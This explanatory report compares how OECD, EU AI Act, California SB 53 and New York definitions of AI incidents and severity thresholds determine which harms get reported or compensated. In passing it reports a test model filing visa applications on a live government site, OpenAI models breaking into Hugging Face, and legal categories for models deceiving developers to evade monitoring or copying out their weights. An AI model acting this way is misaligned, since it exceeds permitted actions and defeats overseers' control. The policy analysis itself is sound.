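# How AI Incident Definitions Decide Who Counts as Harmed

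## What does a definition of an AI incident decide?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system leads to harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian and benefits software wrongly accusing families of fraud. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts 9,001 incidents in three public databases between January 2016 and September 2026. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report some AI incidents, and courts have begun to hear claims from people who say that an AI system injured them or a relative.

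How an AI incident is defined affects what people monitor, report and investigate, and increasingly which companies have legal obligations, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, called "AI incident" an emerging term, and competing definitions remain in use.

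### Incident, hazard, near miss

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote the OECD definitions that many later documents borrow. An AI incident, on their definition, is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which an AI system, or several together, leads to at least one of four harms. The link may be direct or indirect, and the harm may come from the way people develop the system, from the way they use it or from a malfunction. The four harms are:

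- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The notes to the definition broaden these headings considerably. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. Hate speech and damage to a person's reputation fall under rights, and a company's financial loss falls under property. Misuse counts whether or not it is intentional. Harm can also occur before release, for instance when a developer breaks copyright law by training a model on other people's work.

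The definition of a serious AI incident follows the same pattern but requires worse harm: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to judge what "serious" means, but they say that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, which is why the definition includes a series of events.

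The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so. This includes near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead treats near misses as incidents and uses "hazard" for the underlying condition that makes an incident possible. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by human editors, also counts near misses as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's working definition as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. Incident 8 in the catalogue is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which would be a hazard under the OECD's definition if the cars hit nobody.

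The word "alleged" matters as much as "near" in the database's definition, because its editors need only a report that harm occurred, while the OECD definition requires that it did occur. Even so, two years after the database's launch, its review queue held a backlog of reports that did not meet the criteria. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed a second category, "issues", for harms that have yet to occur or come to light.

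In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after the practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and denied that its systems had been compromised. The episode was at most a near miss, which the OECD classes as a hazard and the editors of the database may count as an incident.

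### Three uses of a definition

Whether that difference matters to anyone depends on what people use the definition for. There are three main uses, and each binds different parties.

A definition of an AI incident can decide when a company must report to an authority. This duty usually falls on the developer of the system and sometimes on the organisation that runs it. The person harmed has no part in the process and may never learn that a report exists. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to the authorities and not to the public. The injured person may benefit indirectly if a regulator investigates or the company fixes the fault before it hurts someone else. Reporting rules can still reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general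 cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) contrasts AI safety with ordinary cybersecurity, where the company that files the report is itself the victim of the attack. AI safety is about protecting outsiders from the system, so the duty to report often falls, awkwardly, on the company whose product did the damage. Companies have even more discretion where no duty applies. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits.

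A second use of a definition is to decide which events enter a public database. Editors or software make this decision, which binds nobody outside the database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news coverage of about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. If the software first labels an event an incident but two of the event's three news articles describe hazards, the label changes to "hazard". The OECD does not verify the articles. A person who appears in such a database gains some public visibility, and perhaps the attention of a researcher or journalist, but the entry brings them no finding of fact and no money.

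The remaining use of a definition is to decide who is entitled to compensation. A court, or a public body that runs a compensation scheme, applies the definition to a named individual, and the decision binds whoever has to pay. Japan's certification of people with Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, worked this way. In such cases, the injured person is a party and usually has to supply the evidence.

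Someone whose injury no company reported can still sue for damages, and a regulator's silence is not a finding that the injury did not happen. A company can also report a death as a serious incident without conceding that its system caused it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Paeth and colleagues discuss, officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Incident database editors can record the whole affair as one entry or give each family its own. A single entry may serve their readers well, but a compensation scheme has to consider each family separately.

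The uses affect one another because an incident report may also be the evidence an injured person needs in court. Wei and Heim describe firms that keep fewer records because they fear litigation. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law shielded the reports from legal discovery, the procedure by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Such a shield would probably bring regulators more reports but leave claimants with less evidence.

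### The conditions a harm has to meet

Whatever the use, a harm usually has to meet five conditions before it counts.

1. *The rule covers the system and the activity.* Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that as of May 2026 the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide fell outside any incident reporting scheme. Military uses are a common exclusion. When Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten incidents through a trial procedure for international alerts, a military targeting case dropped out at this step, before any assessment of the harm.
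2. *The harm is of a listed kind.* The OECD's list reaches psychological and reputational harm. A list of deaths, injuries and property damage would not.
3. *The harm is severe enough.* The OECD sets no minimum for an ordinary incident. Reporting laws generally do set one, and it is often far higher than the harm that would support a lawsuit.
4. *The link to the AI system is close enough.* The OECD accepts indirect links. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give examples that run from a self-driving car misreading a road signal to a physician accepting a wrong treatment that a diagnostic tool suggested.
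5. *Someone with the duty or the means to report knows about it.* Companies do not see everything that their systems do. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, and they add that some diffuse harms come to light only if the affected people speak up. Those people seldom go to the state. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency.

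Most definitions don't mention whether anyone knows about the harm, so this condition is easy to overlook. The OECD's 2025 framework would let anyone file a report, including the person affected, but its monitor has so far relied on news articles. Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from news capture a fraction of all harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A slow injury can meet the OECD definition and still go unrecorded because no journalist has interviewed the person harmed.

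A harm must meet all five conditions to be recorded, so a generously worded definition can still exclude most harms. As a hypothetical example, suppose each condition admits four in five harms, independently of the others. Only about a third of all harms would then be recorded, since 0.8⁵ is roughly 0.33.

### Four terms for proving a cause

The fourth condition, the link to the system, causes the most trouble in court. Lawyers have a set of terms for it, which can all be illustrated by the case of a wedding guest who eats undercooked chicken, falls ill the next day and sues the caterer.

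Under the *but-for test*, something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If the guest had already caught a stomach bug and would have been just as ill without the chicken, the chicken fails the test.

*General causation* is whether an exposure can cause a given harm at all. Undercooked chicken can carry bacteria that make people ill, so the guest would have little difficulty showing this.

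*Specific causation* concerns whether the exposure caused this particular person's harm. The guest needs further evidence, such as a laboratory match between the leftovers and a stool sample, or a comparison showing that most people who ate the chicken fell ill and few others did. Courts sometimes express that comparison as a single number, the relative risk.

The *burden of proof* determines who has to convince the decision-maker, and therefore who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In most civil cases the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, so a guest who brings a claim loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

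The burden of linking an AI system to a harm differs greatly between incident databases, reporting frameworks and courts. An editor of the AI Incident Database can admit an event based on an allegation. A person filing under the OECD's framework chooses from a menu that lists the system as a direct cause, a contributing factor or something else. A claimant in court has to prove the link, and often needs documents that only the other side holds.

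### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who applies a rule of this kind can leave out people the system harmed or count people it did not. Reducing either error tends to increase the other, because some people the system injured have weak proof, while some whose illness has another cause have proof that looks strong.

Suppose 1,000 people blame an exposure for their illness and 400 are right. Officials who require strong proof might accept 200 claims, 190 of them correct, so they wrongly pay 10 people and turn away 210 who deserve payment. If they relax the standard and accept 600 claims, 380 of them correct, they turn away only 20 deserving people but wrongly pay 220. No cut-off eliminates both errors. Better evidence can reduce both at once by separating valid claims from invalid ones more accurately, but in the AI case, companies hold much of that evidence.

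Wei and Heim argue that a reporting threshold must not be so low that it floods the system with reports of little use. One hospital study they cite found that fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused none. Staff who have to read every report may take longer to reach the few that matter. But Sidhu and colleagues record the argument that wider reporting would reveal harms that look trivial one at a time and become severe in aggregate. Mengesha and colleagues also note that when cases are left out, analysts can mistake the missing data for an absence of harm.

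How serious each error is depends on how the definition is used. A database editor who admits a false report can correct it the next day, but a court that decides wrongly either takes money from a defendant who did not cause the injury or leaves an injured person without compensation. A database can therefore reasonably use a wider definition than a court does, and a regulator with a small staff can reasonably ask for only the worst cases. Counts become misleading when people use them in a different setting, for example by citing a regulator's short list of serious incidents as evidence that AI systems have injured few people.

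## Which harms do AI reporting laws count?

The reporting laws in the European Union, California and New York all count fewer harms than the OECD definition does. The EU has two sets of rules, one for AI systems in sensitive uses and one for the most capable models. As of December 2026, two of these four sets of rules do not yet bind anyone in practice, because New York's law starts in January 2027 and the EU has postponed the rules that its reporting duty for sensitive uses depends on.

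### High-risk systems in the EU

Many of the duties in the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or the control of water and electricity supply. The list also includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy. General-purpose chatbots and image generators are not among these uses or products.

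Article 3(49) of the Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

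Article 73 of the EU AI Act places the duty to report on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident happened. It has 15 days in most cases, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for an infrastructure disruption or a *widespread infringement*, meaning a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. These periods start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

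These deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could interfere with a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days to act.

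Near misses are not reportable. If a diagnostic system gives a wrong result and the doctor notices before treating the patient, no serious incident has occurred.

### What the Commission means by "serious"

The Act does not define "serious". It required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission announced a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. That date has passed, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version. The draft is therefore the best indication of how regulators will read the four headings, but companies cannot treat it as settled.

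The Commission took its test for serious harm to health from guidance on medical devices. Such harm includes a life-threatening illness or injury, the impairment of a body part or function (even a temporary one), a stay in hospital, and treatment that prevents such an injury or impairment. Chronic disease and harm to an unborn child also count, as does "serious psychological disease" if it keeps the person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. Harm to one person is enough. A system that drove someone into a depression so deep that they stopped working would probably meet the test, but one that left someone anxious and humiliated for months probably would not if they carried on.

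**Property.** Damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The Commission adds that the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price, though damage that makes property unusable will nearly always cost more than that. Regulators should also weigh cultural or historical value, the effect on people's livelihoods and whether anyone can restore the property. These criteria concern things that people own and a system can break, so they are a poor fit for money that a person never receives, such as a refused loan.

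**Infrastructure.** A disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives or destroys key installations. It must also be irreversible. The Commission's examples are a physical plant that has to be rebuilt, hospital or registry records lost for good, a rail junction or substation whose replacement takes years to arrive, and contamination of water, soil or air. A national blackout that ended after twelve hours and ruined no equipment would be serious but reversible, so it would probably not be reportable unless it also killed or seriously injured someone. A provider that cannot yet tell whether the damage is irreversible should send an initial report within the two-day deadline.

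**Environment.** The Commission refers to the EU's directive on environmental crime, under which the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage all matter.

**Fundamental rights** is the only category in Article 3(49) without the word "serious". The European Commission still applies that condition, reasoning that Article 73 covers only serious incidents, and would ask for reports only of significant interference on a large scale. Its examples are recruitment software that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, credit scoring that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods, and face or fingerprint recognition that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. Like Wei and Heim, it wants to avoid flooding authorities with reports that require no action.

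The draft is also narrower than the Act on widespread infringements. On its face, Article 73 makes any such infringement reportable, but the Commission would count one only if it also meets the definition of a serious incident.

### Harms that belong to another regulator

Even a death can fall outside Article 73 if another EU law already covers the product. Under the AI Act, providers of AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, report only breaches of fundamental rights. If a faulty AI-controlled insulin pump kills a patient, the provider reports the death through the separate system for medical devices. The Act's reporting rules do not apply to AI built into cars, aircraft and marine equipment, so a driverless car hitting a pedestrian is not reportable under the Act. In July 2026 the EU extended this exemption to machinery, but it also told the Commission to add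 equivalent requirements, including those of Article 73, to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

Article 73 makes a similar exception for providers that other EU laws already require to report incidents, who have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the article. The Commission's draft applies this exception to AI systems that help run water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure. A provider would still have to report, for instance, that its software for deciding which districts lose power during a shortage repeatedly cuts off poorer ones.

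The draft is inconsistent here. It exempts the whole sector, but the exception in Article 73 depends on whether the *provider* already has an equivalent duty, and a software firm that sells a control system to a water utility may have none. An earlier passage of the draft also treats an irreversible disruption as a serious incident when a utility has reported it under cybersecurity law.

Such exceptions are reasonable because they avoid duplicate reports. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, a utility has to send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. A second report would add work while the utility is still handling the incident and might give the authorities little new information. But the physical harms are then recorded in several sectors' files and not among the AI Act reports.

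### A duty with nothing to apply to

Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but another European Union regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), had entered into force six days earlier and removed most of Article 73's practical effect. It postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and lawmakers concluded that starting on time would raise companies' costs too much.

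The Omnibus does not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter. But it does postpone Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that make a system high-risk. On the most natural reading, until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and no provider owes a report under Article 73. When negotiators reached a provisional deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons also counted incident reporting among the delayed duties. The Omnibus expressly postpones deployers' duty to tell the provider about a serious incident, because that duty is in Section 3.

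The delay will last much longer for systems first sold before the new date, because the AI Act will apply to them only if their design later changes significantly. A vendor that launches a credit-scoring product in November 2027 and never redesigns it would not have to report incidents involving it, even in 2035. The Omnibus extends this exemption to every later copy of the same model. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

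Once reports begin, some will go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), explains that the AI Office will supervise companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change their reporting duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with *systemic risk* to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training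 took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 covers models, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Its incident rules, in Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, keep the reporting deadlines of two days for harm to infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other listed harms, and add one of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whether an outsider takes them or the model copies itself out. OpenAI has already used this channel to report a July 2026 break-in by its own models at the AI company Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that break-in reportable but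 doubt that future incidents will be.

For an injured person, Commitment 9 is wider than Article 73. It lists serious harm to mental health by name, and it covers general chatbots because it does not depend on a high-risk use. It also requires companies to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report them. A company could in principle learn of an injury that was reported only in a local newspaper.

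A company's initial report must identify the harm, the victim or affected group, the chain of events and the model's part in them. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Near misses do not trigger a report and appear in one only as background, when the company has noticed a pattern that may be connected with an actual incident.

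This regime's main limit is that it covers few companies. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and they urged the Commission to keep the number that small as more models pass the computing threshold. Article 55 does not cover a harmful product built on a smaller model.

### California's four critical safety incidents

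California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's alert, describes it as the successor to a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It applies to *frontier developers*, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The statute, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

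1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

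A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: (1) give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or (3) evade the control of its developer or user.

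Summaries of the law sometimes omit harms that it counts. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the statute also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and gravely injured sixty would therefore meet the threshold in the statute but not the one in the synopsis.

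Parts of the law do not depend on the figure of 50. One person's bodily injury is enough when it results from stolen weights or a loss of control, and the deception category requires no injury. The statute is less clear about a catastrophic risk that only partly comes true. If a model helps someone build a weapon that could have killed hundreds but kills three, one could argue either way about whether the risk has "materialised". The statute also does not define "loss of control", although most cases involving a single victim would depend on what that term means.

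Earlier versions of the bill were broader. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one of the amendments made to address opponents' concerns limited certain categories of incident to events that actually cause harm. The legislature explained in its findings that it kept the scope narrow to get early warning of serious harms from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

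A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Members of the public may also report incidents, which no EU rule discussed here provides for directly. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without names, so an injured person could not use it to find out whether a company had reported their case.

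### New York, and room for a federal rule

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a shorter deadline than California's general one. The 72-hour rule survived the final negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original act in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 January 2027.

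The 2026 amendment changed New York's test for a "large" developer from computing power to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also brought some of the state's key definitions into line with California's, so an event outside California's four categories will probably fall outside New York's law as well. The main benefit to regulators is faster reporting.

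Both states have left room for a federal reporting rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict, which developers can then follow instead. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services may approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Until officials designate such a rule, developers must meet the state requirements unless Congress or the courts displace them. That is a real possibility, since Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump had recently issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI.

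### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four invented cases. It assumes that the postponed EU rules for high-risk systems already apply and that a company covered by the relevant law supplied the AI. Results under New York's law should largely match those under California's.

| Case | OECD definition | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
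| A bank refuses one person a loan because of a faulty credit score | Probably an incident. Financial loss can count as harm to property, and there is no minimum. | No. Credit scoring is high-risk, but one refusal is not a large-scale breach of rights and damages no property. | Probably not. Only a breach of rights law would count, and a simple error may not be one. | No. Financial loss counts only as part of a catastrophe costing over $1 billion. |
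| A man kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot | Yes, and a serious one, if the conversations led to his death even indirectly. | No. A general chatbot is not a high-risk system. | Yes, within 10 days, if the company finds or reasonably suspects that its model led to the death. | Probably not. The model was talking to a user as designed, so there was no obvious loss of control. |
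| Someone uses an image generator to make a sexual deepfake of a woman | Yes. Psychological harm and damage to reputation both count. | No. An image generator is not a high-risk system. | Possibly, within 15 days, as serious harm to mental health or a breach of rights law. | No. She has no bodily injury, and the model did what its user asked. |
| An AI control system stops a water plant for an hour | Yes, as a disruption of infrastructure, but not a serious incident. | No. The disruption is reversible, and the draft guidance asks water systems only for breaches of rights. | No, unless the stoppage came from a serious cyberattack that involved the model, which is due in five days. | No. Nobody was hurt and the loss is small. |

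Small changes to the facts would alter several of these answers. The Commission uses a wrongly refused loan to illustrate indirect harm, yet a single refusal is not reportable. If the scoring software relied on postcodes and showed a pattern of rejecting applicants from minority neighbourhoods, the pattern would be reportable under the same draft. If the chatbot user survived and spent a week in hospital, the company would have 15 days to report instead of 10. If the plant's failure contaminated the water supply, the disruption would count as irreversible, though the report might still go elsewhere under the exception for utilities.

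The suicide is the only case that clearly counts under any of the laws, and even then the company's 10 days to report it start only when it learns that its model was involved. If the man's family never finds the conversations, or finds them and contacts no one, the company may never have to report the death.

A law can forbid a harm without requiring anyone to report it, as the deepfake shows. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider intended that use or if such images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban lets regulators impose fines, but it does not require the provider to tell anyone about a particular victim. The code of practice would not cover an app built on a small model either.

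A "no" in the table does not affect other laws. The water company may still have to notify its cybersecurity regulator, and the people harmed may have claims under product liability or other law.

### Harms that appear on no list

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident closely resembles the OECD's but leaves out harm to communities. A flood of fabricated local news that destroyed a town's trust in its council would not clearly fit any category of serious incident in the Act unless it also broke a law protecting fundamental rights. The Commission names the functioning of democratic institutions as a collective interest that a widespread infringement can harm, but in its interpretation such an infringement must also be a serious incident.

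It is less clear whether violations of labour and intellectual property rights count. The OECD names both. The AI Act refers only to fundamental rights, which the Commission takes to mean those in the EU's Charter. The Charter protects fair working conditions and intellectual property, so breaches of either could count under the Act if they meet the test of scale. California's law does not specifically cover either.

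None of the laws lists distress that falls short of illness, damage to a person's reputation, or an individual's financial loss, unless the loss follows from serious damage to property or a breach of rights. These are among the harms an ordinary user is most likely to meet. For example, a chatbot might invent a criminal record for someone, a scoring error might make someone lose a flat, or a companion app might leave a teenager isolated but not ill.

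Lawmakers had reasons to leave some of this out. A reporting duty works best for an event with a date, a place and a company that can notice it. Loss of trust in a community has none of these, and a company would struggle to say when its 15-day reporting period began. Surveys and research are better suited to measuring that kind of harm. Those reasons don't apply to the invented criminal record or the lost flat, which each involve a particular output, a particular person and often a complaint the company has already received.

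## Who falls below the severity thresholds?

If biased software leads an employer to reject a qualified candidate, the employer has probably broken EU law, but the software's provider may not have to report it. This is because of the severity threshold, the minimum amount of harm or number of people harmed for a rule to apply. Some thresholds are based on the number of victims or the amount of money involved, while others require the harm to be widespread or permanent. Nearly all are written as if harm happens in a single event.

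### The "large scale" condition

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 would limit reporting of fundamental-rights breaches to those that are significant and "on a large scale". The Commission argues that the article's wording covers only serious incidents and that authorities would otherwise receive too many reports that need no action.

The term "serious incident" in the EU AI Act is weak evidence that only serious violations of fundamental rights count. The Act defines the term, so the definition settles what is serious, and lawmakers used the word "serious" under every heading except fundamental rights. The OECD's equivalent definition does require a "serious" violation of rights. The Commission's guidance does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could read the fundamental rights heading more widely than the guidance does.

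The practical argument for severity thresholds is stronger. Suppose credit-scoring systems in one country make ten million decisions a year and one in a thousand breaches somebody's rights. Providers would send 10,000 reports a year, nearly 200 a week, and the authority has seven days to act on each. In many of those cases, a bank would need to correct a record, but a regulator would not need to investigate a product.

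The Commission's examples include recruitment software that excludes people by ethnicity, so the rejected candidate's harm is of a kind that qualifies. But one rejection is not large-scale, so her case becomes reportable only when someone connects it with others. The draft doesn't specify how many cases count as large-scale.

Linking individual cases can be difficult. Suppose the same program serves 300 employers, each with 40 applicants, and wrongly rejects one applicant at each. No employer sees more than one bad decision, and one rejection does not trigger an employer's duty to tell the provider about serious incidents, because that duty depends on the same definition. The provider would find all 300 victims only if it compared outcomes across its customers. A careful provider might do so, since other parts of the Act require providers to monitor their systems after sale and employers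 to warn them of certain risks. But the Commission's first stated purpose for Article 73 is to let authorities identify harmful patterns early, and under the large-scale condition they would learn of this one only after the provider had found it.

Scale affects the other headings too. In a footnote to the section on health, the Commission says regulators should generally consider a harm's scale, scope and monetary value when judging how serious it is. The Commission lists a single hospital stay as a serious harm, so the footnote should not exclude one gravely injured person, but it could decide a borderline case. Monetary value is a poor guide to hardship, since after losing €400 one person may have to cancel a weekend away and another may lose their tenancy.

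### Damage that someone can undo

For both high-risk systems and general-purpose models under the code of practice, a disruption of critical infrastructure meets the threshold only if it is serious and irreversible. The Commission's tests for irreversibility mostly concern buildings, equipment, records and the natural environment, but people can suffer a permanent loss even when the infrastructure recovers completely.

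Suppose a hospital schedules its operations with software built on a general-purpose model, and the software fails for four days. Staff restore it with every record intact, so the disruption is reversible. A patient whose tumour became inoperable during the delay could still count under the separate heading for harm to health if someone traced the outcome to the outage, but hundreds of others who waited in pain for a new date would not count.

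The AI Act excludes cases that don't meet its irreversibility condition, whereas Gomez and colleagues, in their trial procedure for international alerts, treat permanent damage that spreads across borders as an extra reason to act. They assess irreversibility in four layers, asking whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical system and return society to its earlier state. A hospital that is running again may meet the first three conditions but not the last.

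### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis described a bill concerned with a higher number of deaths, more than 100.

The harm must also come from a single incident. If an AI agent acting without human oversight defrauded 40,000 pensioners of $20,000 each, the losses would total $800 million. The developer would probably owe the state no report, unless officials treated the fraud as a larger risk that had only partly come true. Losses from a second fraud of the same size six months later would not count toward that total.

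The statute, in AGORA's copy, excludes some harms regardless of size. A fall in share value does not count as lost property. If a model repeats dangerous information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form, the resulting risk does not count as catastrophic, even if many people die. The law also does not cover risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

According to the news site CalMatters, critics object that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out environmental damage, disinformation and the potential of AI systems to perpetuate sexism and racism. The law also does not apply to systems that governments use to profile or score people, which can lead to people being refused services or accused of fraud. That exclusion alone would have left out the families in the Dutch benefits scandal. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, although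 CalMatters says the law targets only companies with $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold applies to duties such as publishing a safety framework.

Other people are not counted because of the model that harmed them. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), from the legal research group LawAI, identifies only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, as publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that the computing threshold would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Developers may report incidents involving such models but do not have to.

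Companies also judge for themselves whether their incidents meet the thresholds. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from a US advocacy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as conceding that the bill "does a little, not enough."

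Defenders of SB 53 reply that it does one job and leaves others to other laws. The libertarian Reason Foundation makes this case in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, but it also worries that reporting could become a formality, with companies filing quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they regulate too early and leave people exposed if they wait. It calls SB 53 a critical first step, meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Voluntary reporting was limited. According to CalMatters, a Stanford University group that tracks AI transparency found that only three of the 13 companies it studied regularly reported incidents.

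This is a good defence of the law's safety frameworks and risk assessments, which are expensive to produce and make most sense for extreme dangers. It is a weaker defence of the incident threshold. On the state's reporting form, a company has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the model was in internal use. Because such a report costs the company little, a lower threshold would mainly burden the officials who read the reports. If the purpose is to gather evidence, a threshold that almost no event meets will produce very little. Singer and colleagues themselves say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

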